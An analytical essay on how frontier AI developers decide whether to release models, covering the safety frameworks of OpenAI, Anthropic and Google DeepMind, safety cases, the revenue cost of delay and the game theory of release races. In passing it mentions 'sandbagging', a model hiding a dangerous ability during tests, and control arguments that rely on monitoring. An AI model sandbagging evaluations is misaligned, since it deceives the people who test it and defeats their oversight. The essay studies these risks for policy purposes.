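Anthropic stated this structure most plainly in the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The company could deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds that ordinary safeguards were appropriate, or if it had passed a threshold and Anthropic had put the stricter "ASL-3" safeguards in place and checked that the model didn't need more. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that the original policy also committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time.

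OpenAI's rules have a similar shape. The following steps come from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and from accounts of it:

1. OpenAI decides which abilities to track. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, substantially new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy, as The Decoder reported. Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement qualify. Less understood dangers, such as a model that copies itself without permission, go on a research list.
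2. It tests whether a model reaches "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, or "Critical" capability, which could open unprecedented ones.
3. For a High model, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment. For a Critical model, they must also do so during development.
4. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards. It can recommend approval, more tests or stronger protections, but OpenAI leaves the final decision to its leadership.

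It is sensible to require that a risk be measurable, since a threshold has to be usable. But this also means that a poorly understood danger starts out without a threshold that could stop a release. Someone who wanted the developer to prove safety would treat poor understanding as a reason for more caution.

It is also unclear what "sufficiently" means. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capability or how confident it had to be in its safeguards. In the terms of the threshold rule, OpenAI commits to reducing p but gives no value for p, B or H. Fortune (2025) also noted that the framework allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

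In 2026 OpenAI had to apply the Critical level for the first time. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach that level in cybersecurity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing another version of its framework. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, which said that Astra, if suitably equipped, could discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out attacks on them without step-by-step human direction. The rating led to stronger safeguards for the release but did not rule it out.

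Two months later OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, the same rating and released it to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said that the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The framework's highest rating therefore affects who gets a model and under what protections, even though "Critical" sounds like a bar on release. Restricted release may be the right policy for a tool that defenders need.

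### Anthropic's two columns

Anthropic has since moved away from the plain if-then rule. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a table of thresholds with two columns of responses. One column lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, and the other lists what it thinks the whole industry should do but says it cannot commit to doing alone.

The least demanding threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For these models, Anthropic plans to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections, which include filters that screen requests and answers, rewards for people who report ways around them, and security controls. It recommends that every developer make "a strong argument" that using the model or stealing its weights will not make individuals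 and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it.

Anthropic's plan differs more from the recommendation for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new weapons of this kind. The recommendation calls for safeguards that would resist even well-resourced attackers, probably with security around level four on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and share proposals for detecting them with policymakers. These are real precautions, but a developer could complete all of them without making the strong argument.

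Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which explain whether it believes the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks. This approach is closer to the threshold rule than the earlier policy was, because it explicitly weighs benefits against risks. It also gives the company more room for judgement, since the earlier thresholds stayed the same even if a model became more useful.

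Loose wording can leave the developer to decide when a rule applies. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a LessWrong post, examines two rules in the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy. The first required Anthropic to publish a discussion of the risks when it "publicly" deployed a significantly more capable model, but the policy did not define public deployment. The second required a discussion within 30 days of Anthropic determining that a model in internal use posed significant additional risks, but the policy set no deadline for making that determination.

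Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, and some outside partners had it for several weeks before the public announcement on 7 April, when the discussion appeared. According to the post, Anthropic probably broke the rule on public deployment, but it is unclear whether it broke the 30-day rule. Both rules concerned publishing information, not permission to release, and by the post's account the lapse probably didn't matter much for safety. Still, a rule that begins with "if we determine" has little force until the company makes that determination.

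### Google DeepMind's safety cases

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels". At these levels, a model could cause severe harm without further protection, in areas such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. The company tests models regularly and sets an alert to go off before a model reaches one of them.

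When a model reaches a level related to misuse, staff develop safeguards and write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company releases the model externally only after an internal governance body finds the case adequate. For some levels related to AI research, it also requires a review before large-scale internal use.

At this point the developer has the burden of proof, since an inadequate safety case should stop the release. But the developer's own governance body decides whether the case is adequate, and the developer doesn't have to write one for a model that is below every level.

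### Grading the frameworks

The most detailed comparison of these documents is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. The paper grades twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives each company a score on each criterion, with quotations, reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

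Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice in the group on every criterion would have scored 54%.

| What the criteria cover | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

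The result most relevant to release by default is that every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the largest risk it will accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Unless a company fixes that limit, neither it nor its critics can show whether a model exceeds it, so in practice whoever has authority to launch decides.

Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" in their rules on important actions, including pausing development, and did not specify who made the final decision or held a veto. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

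These grades measure what companies wrote down, and a company may behave better or worse than its document. Scoring also involved judgement. The benchmark came from an earlier proposal by some of the same people, so a company that managed risk by another method could have lost marks unfairly. The scores predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its document. But the peer ceiling is harder to dismiss than the individual grades, because each practice behind it had already been adopted by at least one company.

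### Software, medicines and aircraft

People who favour release often think of AI models as software, which developers can usually release without first proving that it is safe. People who favour prior approval often compare them with medicines or aircraft, whose makers generally have to show regulators that they are safe before they go into use.

Software companies usually ship a product, wait for users to report faults, and send out repairs. Nobody has to show that a word processor is free of bugs. This works because most faults are cheap and the company can update nearly every copy. (Software that controls an aircraft has to meet much stricter rules, so the custom follows the stakes more than the technology.)

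A hosted chatbot is fairly similar to ordinary software, since the developer can change it overnight. But it is harder to fix. Engineers can often find the faulty lines in an ordinary program, whereas a model's behaviour comes from its weights as a whole, and retraining may fix one behaviour while disturbing another. The comparison with software fails completely when a model with open weights has a dangerous ability, because the developer can't repair the copies people have downloaded. It also fails when a single use does the damage, as it might with a biological weapon, because a fix would come too late.

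Manufacturers must show that a medicine is safe and effective before they can sell it. The United States began requiring evidence of safety in 1938, after a liquid antibiotic containing a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred people. In 1962 it began requiring evidence of effectiveness too. Companies now usually test a drug for a stated condition and at a stated dose, first on small groups and then on larger ones, and the regulator weighs the benefits against the side effects.

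A general-purpose model has no equivalent of the stated condition that a drug is approved to treat. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that decision-makers must look beyond a model's intended uses to its foreseeable misuses, and that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature. A drug trial can count side effects among patients who want to get better, but it does not show how a few hostile people would use the product against others. Weighing benefit against harm also raises fewer questions of fairness for a drug than for a model, because the patient receives most of both.

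Aircraft regulation is a closer comparison because it deals with rare catastrophes. A manufacturer of large airliners must show that no single failure will cause a catastrophe, and that any catastrophic combination of failures is extremely improbable, which by convention means about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers calculate this figure from the failure rates of parts, laboratory tests, and a detailed understanding of how the parts interact, since no one flies a new design for a billion hours to check.

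AI developers have no comparable list of parts with known failure rates. Stelling and colleagues add that older industries learned much of what they know from accidents, and that such learning may come too late if an AI accident is global or irreversible. They also mention "sandbagging", in which a model hides a dangerous ability during tests, a problem that doesn't arise when engineers load-test an aircraft wing.

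Neither approach fully applies to AI models. The software approach relies on being able to reverse mistakes, and the aircraft approach relies on being able to predict them. With the most capable models, developers may be unable to do either. If so, the comparison with aircraft gives them a reason to be cautious but not a workable method for acting on it.

### Showing that a model is safe

Affirmative safety is the proposal that developers should have to produce positive evidence that a model's risks are acceptable before they release it. Under this approach, a lack of evidence of danger would not be enough. The usual vehicle is a safety case, like the ones Google DeepMind requires for its most capable models. Stelling and colleagues describe three kinds of argument that it can contain:

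- An inability argument tries to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability. For example, it may fail at every stage of a cyberattack even when experts help it.
- A control argument concedes the ability and tries to show that filters, monitoring and access limits would prevent the harm.
- An alignment argument tries to show that the model is unlikely to attempt something harmful, even if it could.

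Developers who follow a framework already make some of these arguments once a model crosses a threshold. Affirmative safety would also require such arguments for models that appear not to have crossed any threshold, and for dangers that nobody has listed. This would be a substantial change, because most of the companies in the SaferAI study scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

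Developers' language has been moving in this direction. Anthropic asks for "strong arguments" in its recommendations to the industry. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases, along with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to customers. Later that month, OpenAI proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards when a model passes a capability threshold, though it acknowledged that this takes judgement. Under this proposal, a model below the threshold would still be released by default.

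The main objection to affirmative safety is that there is no accepted method for it. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of frontier AI, and they find that some emerging safety practices conflict with established risk management. Anthropic concedes that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold or which protections would be enough, and that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good assessment. If regulators demanded proof that no one knows how to give, they would either effectively ban new models or accept documents that look rigorous but prove little. The second outcome might be worse than having no requirement, because people would trust the documents.

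This is a good argument against requiring the standard of proof expected of an airliner, but a weaker one against affirmative safety in general. For many models, the developer could argue that the model is unable to cause the harm in question, which is the easiest case to make. Anthropic expects early arguments about sabotage by AI systems to be fairly simple for the same reason. The requirement would become demanding only as models gained abilities that made that argument false.

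The missing method also undermines confidence in release, because if nobody can reliably show that a powerful model's risk is below the threshold, a developer that releases it is relying on the default and not on evidence. That seems reasonable for a hosted model with modest abilities, because the possible loss is limited and the developer can correct mistakes. It is much harder to defend for open weights with abilities near the top of a framework's scale, where H is large and nobody can undo the release.

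A stricter burden would also need a judge other than the developer. Anthropic thinks that third parties should ultimately decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. Amodei's proposals for legislation include government authority to block models "deemed unsafe", as summarised in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Anthropic's earlier draft bill would block only models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). An outside judge with the power to block unsafe models would be a considerable change, but the developer could still release a model if the judge could not tell whether it was safe.

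## What a withheld model costs its developer

A developer that withholds a finished model gives up whatever customers would have paid for it. People who think developers can't afford this usually reason as follows:

1. A developer must pay for the computing power to train and run a model before the model earns anything.
2. Customers pay for models they can use, and investors put in money because they expect customers to pay.
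3. A new model loses its advantage quickly, as rivals catch up and prices fall.
4. So each month of withholding costs the developer money that it can't recover later.

The best evidence on this cost comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its initial public offering. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results a week later. OpenAI had not yet listed its shares, so most figures for its finances come from press reports, which often cite unnamed sources.

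### Paying for computing power in advance

Computing is Anthropic's largest expense. In the first half of 2026 the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, or 55% of its revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026). A year earlier it had spent $2.33 billion, about twice its revenue.

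Anthropic has to book much of this capacity years ahead, before it knows how much customers will use. These contracts commit it to paying Google at least $114.5 billion, Amazon at least $110 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion, and it owes most of that however little capacity it uses. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic's commitments total about $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. That total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

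| Period | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | nearly $4.6 billion | loss of over $8 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $4.73 billion | loss of about $1.7 billion |
| April–June 2026 | about $11.6 billion | profit of $0.97 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | loss of $0.57 billion |

(The 2025 figures come from Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, which covered a draft of the prospectus. The first-quarter loss is the half-year loss of $693 million with the second-quarter profit taken out. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but this was mainly an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares, and the company did not spend the money.)

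At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would earn about $68 billion in a year, slightly less than the payments it must make in the next 12 months. Primack (2026) concludes in *Anthropic files for its IPO* that AI companies need more investment because their revenue isn't keeping pace with their spending. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi considers the company profitable for the purposes that matter most. Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year, and it still holds most of the $141 billion it has raised. These views are compatible, since Primack's concerns the coming decade and thezvi's the past six months. Anthropic could survive a few bad quarters, but it has ordered computing power on the assumption that its revenue will keep growing.

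A developer has to pay for future computing capacity even if its new model earns nothing, which gives it a reason to release the model. The money already spent on training isn't a reason, because it is gone whether or not the developer releases the model.

### What customers and investors pay for

About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay based on how much they use Claude. Some large customers have agreed to spend a minimum amount, but Business Today reports that many have no long-term contract. They can therefore move work to a rival's model fairly quickly. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that it must keep releasing more capable models to attract customers and increase revenue.

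After the US government intervened over Anthropic's models in June, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model, for fear that a similar order would cost it billions in revenue. His comment was about government orders, but a developer would lose just as much revenue if it chose to withhold the model.

Investors don't always insist on a product. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, reportedly raised about $3 billion within a year without selling anything, but its investors had accepted a long wait from the start. A developer that spends on Anthropic's scale needs customers, because that sum is less than 5% of what Anthropic owes in the next 12 months.

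### How long a lead lasts

A model's lead over its competitors can be short. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. By late October thezvi judged Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available, "at least for now", with new OpenAI models expected. If that judgement is right, Astra's lead over Anthropic's models lasted at most 19 days. One pair of launches can't establish how long leads typically last, and customers disagree about which model is best for their work.

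Prices for a given level of ability also fall. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it charged $30 per million input tokens (fragments of text). Fourteen months later it launched GPT-4o, which did better on most of OpenAI's tests, at $5. If OpenAI had held GPT-4 back until then, it could have charged perhaps a sixth of the original price.

But customers switch models more slowly than the rankings change. Anthropic's revenue grew by about $6.9 billion from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, and by about $5.4 billion from the second to the third. thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to rivals' better models and customers' dislike of several Anthropic releases, and mentions claims that usage drops in the summer. He also lists the data-retention rules for Claude Fable, which are a safety measure. So a quarter in which Anthropic's models compared badly with its rivals' may have reduced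 its growth by about a fifth, but revenue still rose by 47%. The market was growing very fast, which would hide some customer losses. If it had stopped growing, Anthropic's revenue might have fallen.

### A seven-week delay

Suppose, for example, that a developer expects a new model to add $12 billion a year to its revenue. Each week of delay costs it 12/52, or about $0.23 billion, and seven weeks cost about $1.6 billion.

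This calculation assumes that the developer never recovers the revenue lost to the delay. Suppose the model would lead the market for 26 weeks and bring in $6 billion if released on time. It would earn nothing after that, because a rival will launch something better on a fixed date. A seven-week delay would leave only 19 weeks of sales, worth $4.4 billion, so the developer would lose the full $1.6 billion.

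If the rival is also seven weeks late, the model still earns $6 billion over 26 weeks, only seven weeks later. At an interest rate of 10% a year, that delay costs about $80 million, a twentieth of the original figure.

The loss also shrinks if customers stay with the developer's older model. Suppose $8 billion of the expected $12 billion is business that existing customers would otherwise take to a rival, and $4 billion is new spending. If those customers wait, the developer loses only the new spending, about $0.54 billion over seven weeks. But if they leave and some don't return, the cost continues after the launch. Losing customers worth $1 billion a year for two years would add $2 billion.

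| What happens during the seven weeks | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|
| The rival launches on time and the lost weeks are gone | $1.6 billion |
| Existing customers stay with the older model | $0.54 billion |
| The rival is also seven weeks late | about $0.08 billion |
| Customers worth $1 billion a year leave for two more years | $3.6 billion |

The highest cost in the table is about 45 times the lowest, for the same model and the same length of delay. A developer usually doesn't know when its rival will launch, and has reason to fear the date that would cost it most. This also explains why Anthropic, in thezvi's reading of the prospectus, is unwilling to slow down alone. If every leading developer waited, each would lose far less.

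Anthropic's experience with Claude Mythos Preview suggests that customers can be patient. The company's revenue more than doubled in the quarter when it announced that it was withholding the model. Fortune (2026) had called the decision unusual for a company preparing to list its shares, but said it could pay off in the long run. The growth shows that a developer can hold back its strongest model and still expand very quickly on its others. Withholding Mythos Preview may still have cost Anthropic revenue, because the figures don't include what it would have earned by selling the model to everyone.

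A shortage of computing power can also reduce the cost of withholding a model. Without enough capacity, Anthropic "cannot sell the intelligence", an analyst says in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. A developer whose servers are already full can't add $12 billion of sales by launching another model unless the new model earns more per chip than the old one. Until the launch, it can use the servers to run older models or do its own research. A developer with idle servers loses more by waiting, because it pays for them anyway.

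Delay can also save money. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may discover some abilities only after deployment and have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense" (quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, 2026). Insurance may not help much. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If a serious failure would cost the developer $20 billion, seven weeks of repairs costing $1.6 billion would break even by making the failure eight percentage points less likely. If the repairs cost $80 million, a reduction of 0.4 percentage points would be enough.

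These calculations leave out harm to outsiders, so a delay that leaves the developer worse off may still greatly benefit everyone else.

Developers already give up some revenue for safety. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, about as much as the seven-week delay in the example would cost. The company expects the share to decline as it enforces its rules better.

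### Earning without general release

A developer might recover some of the lost revenue by selling the withheld model to a few partners at a high price. To replace $12 billion a year, 50 partners would each have to pay $240 million a year. Some customers spend that much. Anthropic's five largest accounts brought in about 21% of its third-quarter revenue, or roughly $700 million each in three months.

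But those customers may not want a restricted model. The New Republic reports that the two largest are widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, which probably spend so much because they build Claude into products for their own users. A licence limited to a partner's own security team would be worth much less to them. Partner sales also do little to bring in new customers. Anthropic's prospectus calls individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", meaning that people try Claude themselves and then persuade their employers to buy it. They can't do that with a model they have never used. Selected partners can probably pay for a specialised model, but they are unlikely to replace the public as the main source of revenue for a general one.

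Developers can also use the withheld model to train a weaker one and sell that. In April 2025, Meta used its largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, to help train a smaller model, Maverick, and released only the smaller one. If a weaker model brought in 60% of the expected revenue, the seven-week delay in the example would cost about $0.65 billion instead of $1.6 billion.

Anthropic does something similar without training a separate model, by selling Fable, the restricted form of Mythos, to the public. This seems the most promising alternative, because most customers want help with ordinary work and would hardly notice the missing abilities. It works less well if the same ability makes a model both useful and dangerous. A model that writes excellent software will usually be good at finding flaws in software, and a weaker model trained on its outputs may learn both.

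Finally, a developer can keep the model and sell what it produces, such as drug candidates or software repairs. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, uses AI to design medicines. In January 2024 it announced agreements under which Eli Lilly and Novartis would pay it $82.5 million upfront and up to nearly $3 billion more if the projects reach certain goals. The upfront payments equal less than three days of the revenue in the example, and most of the rest depends on years of laboratory work and clinical trials. A developer with Anthropic's bills could add such sales to its income but could not rely on them to pay for next year's computing power.

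### What a stock-market listing adds

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, and the shares opened at $111.50, above the offer price of $83. Even at $83, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting all employee shares and options. That was about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, and investors pay that much only if they expect far higher revenue later.

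This makes a delay look more expensive. At a market value of $2 trillion, a 1% fall in the share price would cost shareholders $20 billion, over twelve times the $1.6 billion of lost revenue in the example. Investors might well react that strongly if they thought the delay meant the company was falling behind. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* describes a scenario in which OpenAI releases a more powerful chatbot, analysts decide that Anthropic is too slow and too safe, and Anthropic's executives face angry investors at the next quarterly results, even if they made the right decision.

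But public shareholders can't vote Anthropic's leaders out. The seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects four of the seven directors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. An Anthropic director who voted to withhold a profitable model would therefore have a stronger legal defence than a director of an ordinary company. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this status could lead some investors to value the shares less, but there was little sign of that in the first day's trading.

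So shareholders put pressure on the company mainly through the share price. A low price makes it more expensive to raise money and harder to attract staff with shares. The price also affects the people who decide on releases. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, while most existing holders must wait up to 180 days and the founders up to a year. Anyone waiting to sell who argues for withholding a model may be arguing against their own financial interest. Some of the new investors have a further interest in growth because they make or design the chips that AI companies use. These are Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC, which bought shares alongside Alphabet and Microsoft in a separate $26 billion placement.

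The listing also gave Anthropic about $79 billion in new cash, which makes a delay easier to afford. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that day to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe, and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." The prospectus disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to protect it better against theft, and investors still bought the shares above the planned price range. But that delay came before the listing, and the promise will be tested when a rival has launched a better model and Anthropic's share price is falling.

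Under US securities law, a company going public must also describe the main risks of the investment in its prospectus, and buyers can sue if it leaves out or misstates an important fact. Anthropic devoted 93 of 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it can't guarantee it will correctly identify the abilities it should restrict, as summarised in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

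None of this requires the company to withhold a model. The law protects people who buy shares, and a clear warning mostly shields the company from their lawsuits, because investors who were told about a danger will find it hard to claim later that they were deceived. A hospital that is attacked gains nothing directly from the warning, although its lawyers could use the prospectus as evidence that management knew about the danger.

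The duty may have more effect on what a listed developer can say about a particular model. The developer must update its account of important risks in later reports, and it can be liable if it misleads investors. Shareholders may have grounds to sue if it publicly says it is withholding a model for safety when the main reason is a shortage of chips, or if it calls a model safe while its own staff have serious doubts.

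## How competition pushes towards release, and sometimes towards secrecy

How much a developer loses by delaying a release depends mostly on what its rivals do in the meantime, and their losses from delaying depend in turn on what it does. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on each other, offers a simple model of the result.

### Two developers with comparable models

Suppose developers A and B have each finished a model of about the same ability, and each must decide whether to release it without knowing what the other will do. The table shows what each outcome is worth to the developers, not to the public, with A's number first.

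| | B withholds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A withholds | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A releases | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If two rival developers both withhold their models, neither loses customers to the other and both have time to fix problems. If only one releases, it takes customers from its rival. If both release, they split the market after a rushed launch.

If B withholds, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by withholding. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 1 by withholding. So A does better by releasing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore release and get 2, although both would get 3 if they both withheld. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to withhold doesn't solve it, because each developer would gain by breaking the promise. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google was in the position of the developer that withholds while the other releases, and it announced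 Bard within ten weeks.

The result depends on the payoffs. Suppose a lone releaser gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because it would have to pay for any damage, or because customers would distrust a model that its rival thought too dangerous to sell. A now does better to withhold if its rival withholds (3 against 2), but still does better to release if its rival releases (2 against 1). Mutual withholding and mutual release are now both stable, so the outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

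If A thinks that B will withhold with probability q, withholding is worth 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q to A. Releasing is worth 2 whatever B does, so A should withhold if q is above one half. If a lone releaser gets x instead of 2, q has to be above 1 / (4 − x), which is one third when x is 1 and two thirds when x is 2.5. When x is 3 or more, withholding is never better for A, even if A is certain that B will withhold.

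Developers also face each other again with every new model, which can make mutual withholding stable even with the original payoffs. Suppose each developer withholds until the other releases, and from then on releases every time. A developer that releases first gains 1 immediately (4 instead of 3) but loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). If the chance of another round is always above one half, the expected loss is larger than the gain.

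I don't expect this to work reliably for AI. A developer that thinks its next model will put it permanently ahead has no reason to care about later rounds. Withholding is also hard to see from outside, since a rival that hasn't launched anything may be holding a model back or may not have finished one.

A developer that is far ahead can delay release without losing customers to an equally good product, as Anthropic did with its first Claude model in 2022.

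### "Someone else will release it anyway"

People often defend a release by saying that someone else would soon release something similar. This argument is strongest when the public can already use a model with the same ability and no better safeguards, because releasing another then adds little danger and withholding it mostly costs the developer money.

But a prediction that somebody will release a similar model can be wrong. Connor Leahy announced that he would publish what he thought was a reproduction of the largest GPT-2, but he didn't. A rival may also release its model later than predicted. If the rival would have released in six months, a developer that releases now gives attackers six extra months of use and defenders six fewer months to prepare. And the rival might have sold a filtered service to vetted customers, which would be a weak reason to publish open weights.

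The belief that another developer will release anyway can also make itself true. Suppose five developers would all prefer to withhold their models, but each releases only because it expects another will. Each can then point to the other four releases as evidence that it was right. An outsider who saw only the releases couldn't tell that they were all avoidable.

Even if the prediction is correct, it is at least as good a reason for an agreement as for a release. A developer that would rather withhold its model, and releases it only because of its rivals, should want a rule that binds both it and its rivals.

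### When one developer is enough

At least one developer can be fairly likely to release a model even when every developer is reluctant. If each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of releasing a certain kind of model, the chance that at least one does is about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). With ten developers, it is about 65%.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. In their set-up, each person wants to act only if the action would be good for the world, but judges its value with some error. Any one of them can act alone, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic person, who has probably overestimated the action's value the most. Auctions have a similar problem, since the winning bidder for an oil field is often the company that most overestimated how much oil it held.

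They recommend that people in this position give weight to the group's judgement instead of acting on their own. This can make a very large difference. Suppose that a type of model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that each developer's assessment is right 90% of the time. A developer that finds its model safe should be 90% confident in that result. If the developer then learns that four others independently assessed equivalent models and found them dangerous, the odds become 729 to 1 that the model is dangerous.

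The 41% figure assumes that the five developers judge independently, but real AI developers use similar tests, read each other's reports and hire each other's staff. If all five always reached the same judgement, the chance of at least one release would be 10%, the same as for a single developer. If they tended to make the same mistakes, but not always, the chance would be between 10% and 41%.

However, developers that watch each other also copy each other. Suppose the five make their first decisions independently, and after any release each of the others follows with probability 0.8. The chance of at least one release is still 41%, but the expected number of releases rises from 0.5 to about 1.7. This hardly matters for open weights, because attackers need only one copy. For hosted services, every further release adds another set of filters that attackers can try to get around.

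Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg also assumed that everyone was trying to do good. A developer that profits from release has another reason to believe the optimistic assessment, so competition probably makes the curse worse than in their version.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both have rules that depend partly on what their rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

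This clause is the stronger version of the argument about someone else, because it applies only after the other developer has acted. If every company had the same clause and followed it, none would lower its safeguards first. But one careless developer could lead the others to lower theirs, and being "more protective" than that developer requires little if it has almost no protections. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met most of the conditions.

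The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, reasoning that it would then be adding little to the risk. In that case, it would acknowledge the overall danger and urge the US government to regulate.

Anthropic went further in version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, by dropping its commitment to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It no longer promises to pause if it doesn't have a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead.

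That position is coherent, but it leaves out the case where two developers have comparable models, which is when competition makes withholding hardest. The policy may also weaken rivals' reasons for holding back their own models, because a competitor that reads it has less reason to expect Anthropic to hold back in a close race and so lowers its estimate of q.

Neither company has to use these clauses, and Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview less than two months after the new policy took effect. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", but a rival deciding whether to wait would probably want a firmer commitment.

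### Open weights as a business strategy

Some developers compete by giving their models away. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, calls this "strategic market openness" and links it to the contest for technological leadership. Foster's examples are Meta, which reportedly planned $60–65 billion of capital spending while offering its Llama models for free, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which published R1 and Qwen3 under nearly open-source terms.

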